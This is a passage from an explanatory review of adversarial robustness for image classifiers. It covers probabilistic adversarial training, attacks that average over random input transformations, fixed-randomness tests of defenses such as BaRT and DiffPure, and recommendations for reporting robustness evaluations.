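*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) modifies worst-case training to reduce its focus on extreme examples. It searches for damaging perturbations with random steps that favor a high loss and a small change to the image. It then weights each training example in proportion to e^(−β × loss), so the most extreme examples count less.

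On CIFAR-10, the smaller of the two networks resisted random noise of scale 0.1 in 95.5% of cases with this method and 95.3% with ordinary worst-case training. At scale 0.2, the figures were 80.6% and 77.0%. Under a gradient attack, its accuracy was 32.5% with this method and 45.8% with worst-case training. The method therefore lowered worst-case accuracy by 13 points while improving resistance to random noise by 0.2 to 3.6 points. These tests also used pixel noise, so the method has not been shown to help with rotations.

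It's unclear how much the weights contributed. The paper suggests a β of about 0.001, because larger values can concentrate nearly all the weight on the easiest images. With that value, an example with a loss of 10 receives only 1% less weight than one with a loss of 0.1. Removing the weights lowered one network's score on CIFAR-100 from 67.1% to 64.0% at scale 0.2, but another network's score stayed at 59.8%. Some of the 3.1-point drop may be variation between training runs.

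### Attackers search for rare failures

Tolerating errors on 1% of perturbations limits how often a model fails by chance, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker who can compute which perturbations cause errors. For 88.6% of images, Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model correctly classified at least 99% of noisy versions, but a gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 0.7%.

An attacker does not need gradients to find a rotation and shift that cause an error. A hundred random draws are likely to hit a failure region that covers only 1% of the allowed transformations, and a grid search can find one even more reliably. An attacker who uploads a digital image can then apply that exact angle and shift.

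A physical attacker has less control. If the allowed angles run from −30 to 30 degrees, a failure region covering 1% of them may be only 0.6 degrees wide. An attacker who aims for the middle of it but can only place the object to within 3 degrees will hit it about one time in ten. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating some narrow failures, but it is weaker when the attacker can slowly turn the object in front of the camera or when one wrong frame is enough.

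If an attacker can't control the pose exactly, a defender can average the failure rate over the likely positioning error around each intended pose, then look for the pose with the highest average. This gives wide failure regions more weight than narrow ones, but it doesn't discount a dangerous region just because ordinary users rarely encounter it.

### When the defense transforms its own inputs

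In the tests above, the transformation distribution is an assumption about cameras or attackers. Some defenders choose the transformations themselves. Before classifying each input, they randomly crop, rotate or blur it, or add noise, hoping that this will stop an adversarial perturbation from working. An attacker who knows the system knows this distribution exactly, because it is part of the program.

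When a defense makes random choices, the same image can receive different labels on different attempts, so the model's accuracy on that image is a probability over those choices. An attacker or tester has to average over them to estimate the chance that one attempt succeeds. A worst-case search over them would be inappropriate because neither side controls which choices are drawn.

The attack still has to average the quantity that determines the defense's output. Most of these defenses classify several transformed copies and take a majority vote, but some average the label probabilities and output the most probable label. Suppose a defense averages the probabilities, and there are two labels and two equally likely transformations. One perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 under the first transformation and 0.03 under the second. The average is 0.51, so the defense still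 outputs the correct label. Another perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 under both transformations, so the defense outputs the wrong label. The average log loss is 1.76 for the first perturbation and 1.20 for the second, so an EOT attack that maximizes average log loss would choose the first, which doesn't fool the defense.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found that poorly optimized attacks had made random transformation defenses look much stronger than they were. They first rebuilt BaRT, a 2019 defense that applies many random transformations in sequence, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, so the original test used the gradients of small networks trained to imitate them.

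This approximation left the defended model with 52% accuracy. Using exact gradients wherever they existed reduced that to 25%. One problem with the approximation was that each output pixel of an imitating network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moved pixels much further.

Sitawarin and colleagues then used only transformations with exact gradients and tuned their strength and probability to make the strongest defense they could. The table shows the defense's accuracy under three attacks that average over random transformations. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled.

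| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

The new attack averages the model's raw scores before computing a margin loss, which makes the gradient less noisy. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections and combines several kinds of momentum, which carry information from one step to the next. On Imagenette, changing only the optimizer reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. A defender who tests with ordinary EOT may use the right objective and still badly overestimate a model's robustness.

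Training the defended model on the attack's examples helped little on Imagenette, where accuracy under attack rose to 8.7%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to 41.3%, below the 45.3% of a model with ordinary worst-case training and no random transformations. The attack used in training took 50 steps, while the full attack needed more than a thousand before accuracy leveled off, so the model may have learned to resist only weak attacks.

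### Why the random transformations often add little

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an attacker needs EOT against a model that rotates each input by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. The attack fooled the model on every image both with EOT, using ten steps of five random rotations each, and without it, using 50 steps of one rotation each. Both versions use the same number of gradients.

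They also repeated published attacks on five other randomized defenses, drawing only one random sample per step. With the step size or the number of steps adjusted, the attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. A long attack uses a different random draw at each step, so it averages over the draws across steps. EOT helped only when the randomness was strong. Against heavy random noise, for example, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

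Stronger randomness also weakens the defense when the model learns to handle it. A model that gives the same answer for every random transformation of an image behaves as if it had no defense. Gao and colleagues found that a defense using up to six of BaRT's transformations became nearly useless after they trained the model on transformed images to restore its accuracy.

They explained this with a simple example. Each input is one number, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the number's sign, and the defense adds a random amount with a mean of 1 to the input. The table applies their formulas to an attacker who can move each input by 0.5 and a defense whose random amount has a standard deviation of 1.

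| System | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random amount added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Random amount added and classifier adjusted | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Adjusted classifier with a vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The defense raises the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, but only because the system makes more mistakes before the attack. The system's accuracy under attack is lower than with no defense. Voting restores the accuracy and removes the apparent benefit. As with *PRBench*, a system that is worse overall can score better when the score leaves out initial errors.

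### Repeated attempts and fixed random draws

Randomness can also help an attacker who gets more than one attempt. If a randomized model labels an attacked image correctly with probability p, it labels it correctly on all of N independent attempts with probability p^N. For p = 0.95 and 20 attempts, that probability is 36%. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that if the model's random draws were fixed, it would give the same answer for an image every time, so the attacker would gain nothing by resubmitting it.

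They therefore fixed the random draws in three randomized defenses and attacked them again. Two were about as robust as before. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a *diffusion model*, which generates images by turning noise into pictures step by step. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, compared with 88% for the original. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the original.

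Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise rather than from the randomness. That is plausible, but the 21-point gap may exist because the random version really was harder to fool, or because the attack was too weak to handle its noisy gradients. In either case, a fixed version is useful to a tester because ordinary attacks work properly on it.

Randomness has a clearer benefit against an attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes attackers who send each image five or ten times and average the answers. Averaging weakened the defense but did not remove its benefit, and the attacker could make only a fifth or a tenth as many updates with the same number of queries.

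### Later defenses based on diffusion models

Research on randomized defenses has since focused on diffusion models. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), EOT became the standard way to test them, and a thorough evaluation found that earlier work had overestimated their robustness. *ADBM* (2024) describes a stricter test that computes gradients through the entire noise-removal process and uses many random draws and attack steps.

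Approximate gradients are a particular problem for these defenses. A common approximation treats the defense as if it returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image only slightly, but not for diffusion models, which make larger changes even to unattacked images.

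In *NADD*, Nguyen and Ta (2026) added more noise during the process and reported 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 4/255, about two points above the previous best. They say the gain does not rely on hiding gradients. But AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of the randomized defense that Sitawarin and colleagues tested, so an attack designed for *NADD* could well reduce its accuracy further. All of this work concerns digital pixel changes, not changes in the camera's viewpoint.

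### What to test and report

For ordinary use, the defender should collect images from the real camera in the proportions in which they occur and report the average error rate with its uncertainty. If the error rate is about 2%, measuring it with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 4,900 independent images. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so the same precision would take many more of them.

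If the attacker can choose the pose, the defender should report the allowed range, the grid spacing and the share of images the model classifies correctly at every setting. The defender should also test whether a finer grid lowers accuracy. When Yang and colleagues repeated the search on some of their models with 7,500 settings instead of 775, accuracy fell only slightly. The report should also include the width of the failure regions, since a physical attacker can hit a wide one more easily.

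For a fixed object, the defender should design new perturbations against the complete defended system, because reusing old ones tests only whether an attack made for another model still works. EOT and max-min attacks should have the same perturbation limit and use similar amounts of computation. The defender should report each attack's success rate by distance and angle for several separately made objects, along with the error rates for unaltered objects.

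An evaluation of a randomized defense should use exact gradients where possible, run enough attack steps for accuracy to level off, and include a test with fixed random draws. It should report accuracy for one attempt and for as many attempts as a real attacker could make. Formal certification can prove that no perturbation within a stated limit changes a prediction, but the proof covers only the kinds of perturbation included in its assumptions.

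Every accuracy figure should be a fraction of all test images, including those the model gets wrong before any attack. A defender can also report the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under attack, but choosing a model by that share alone could favor one that makes more errors both with and without an attacker.
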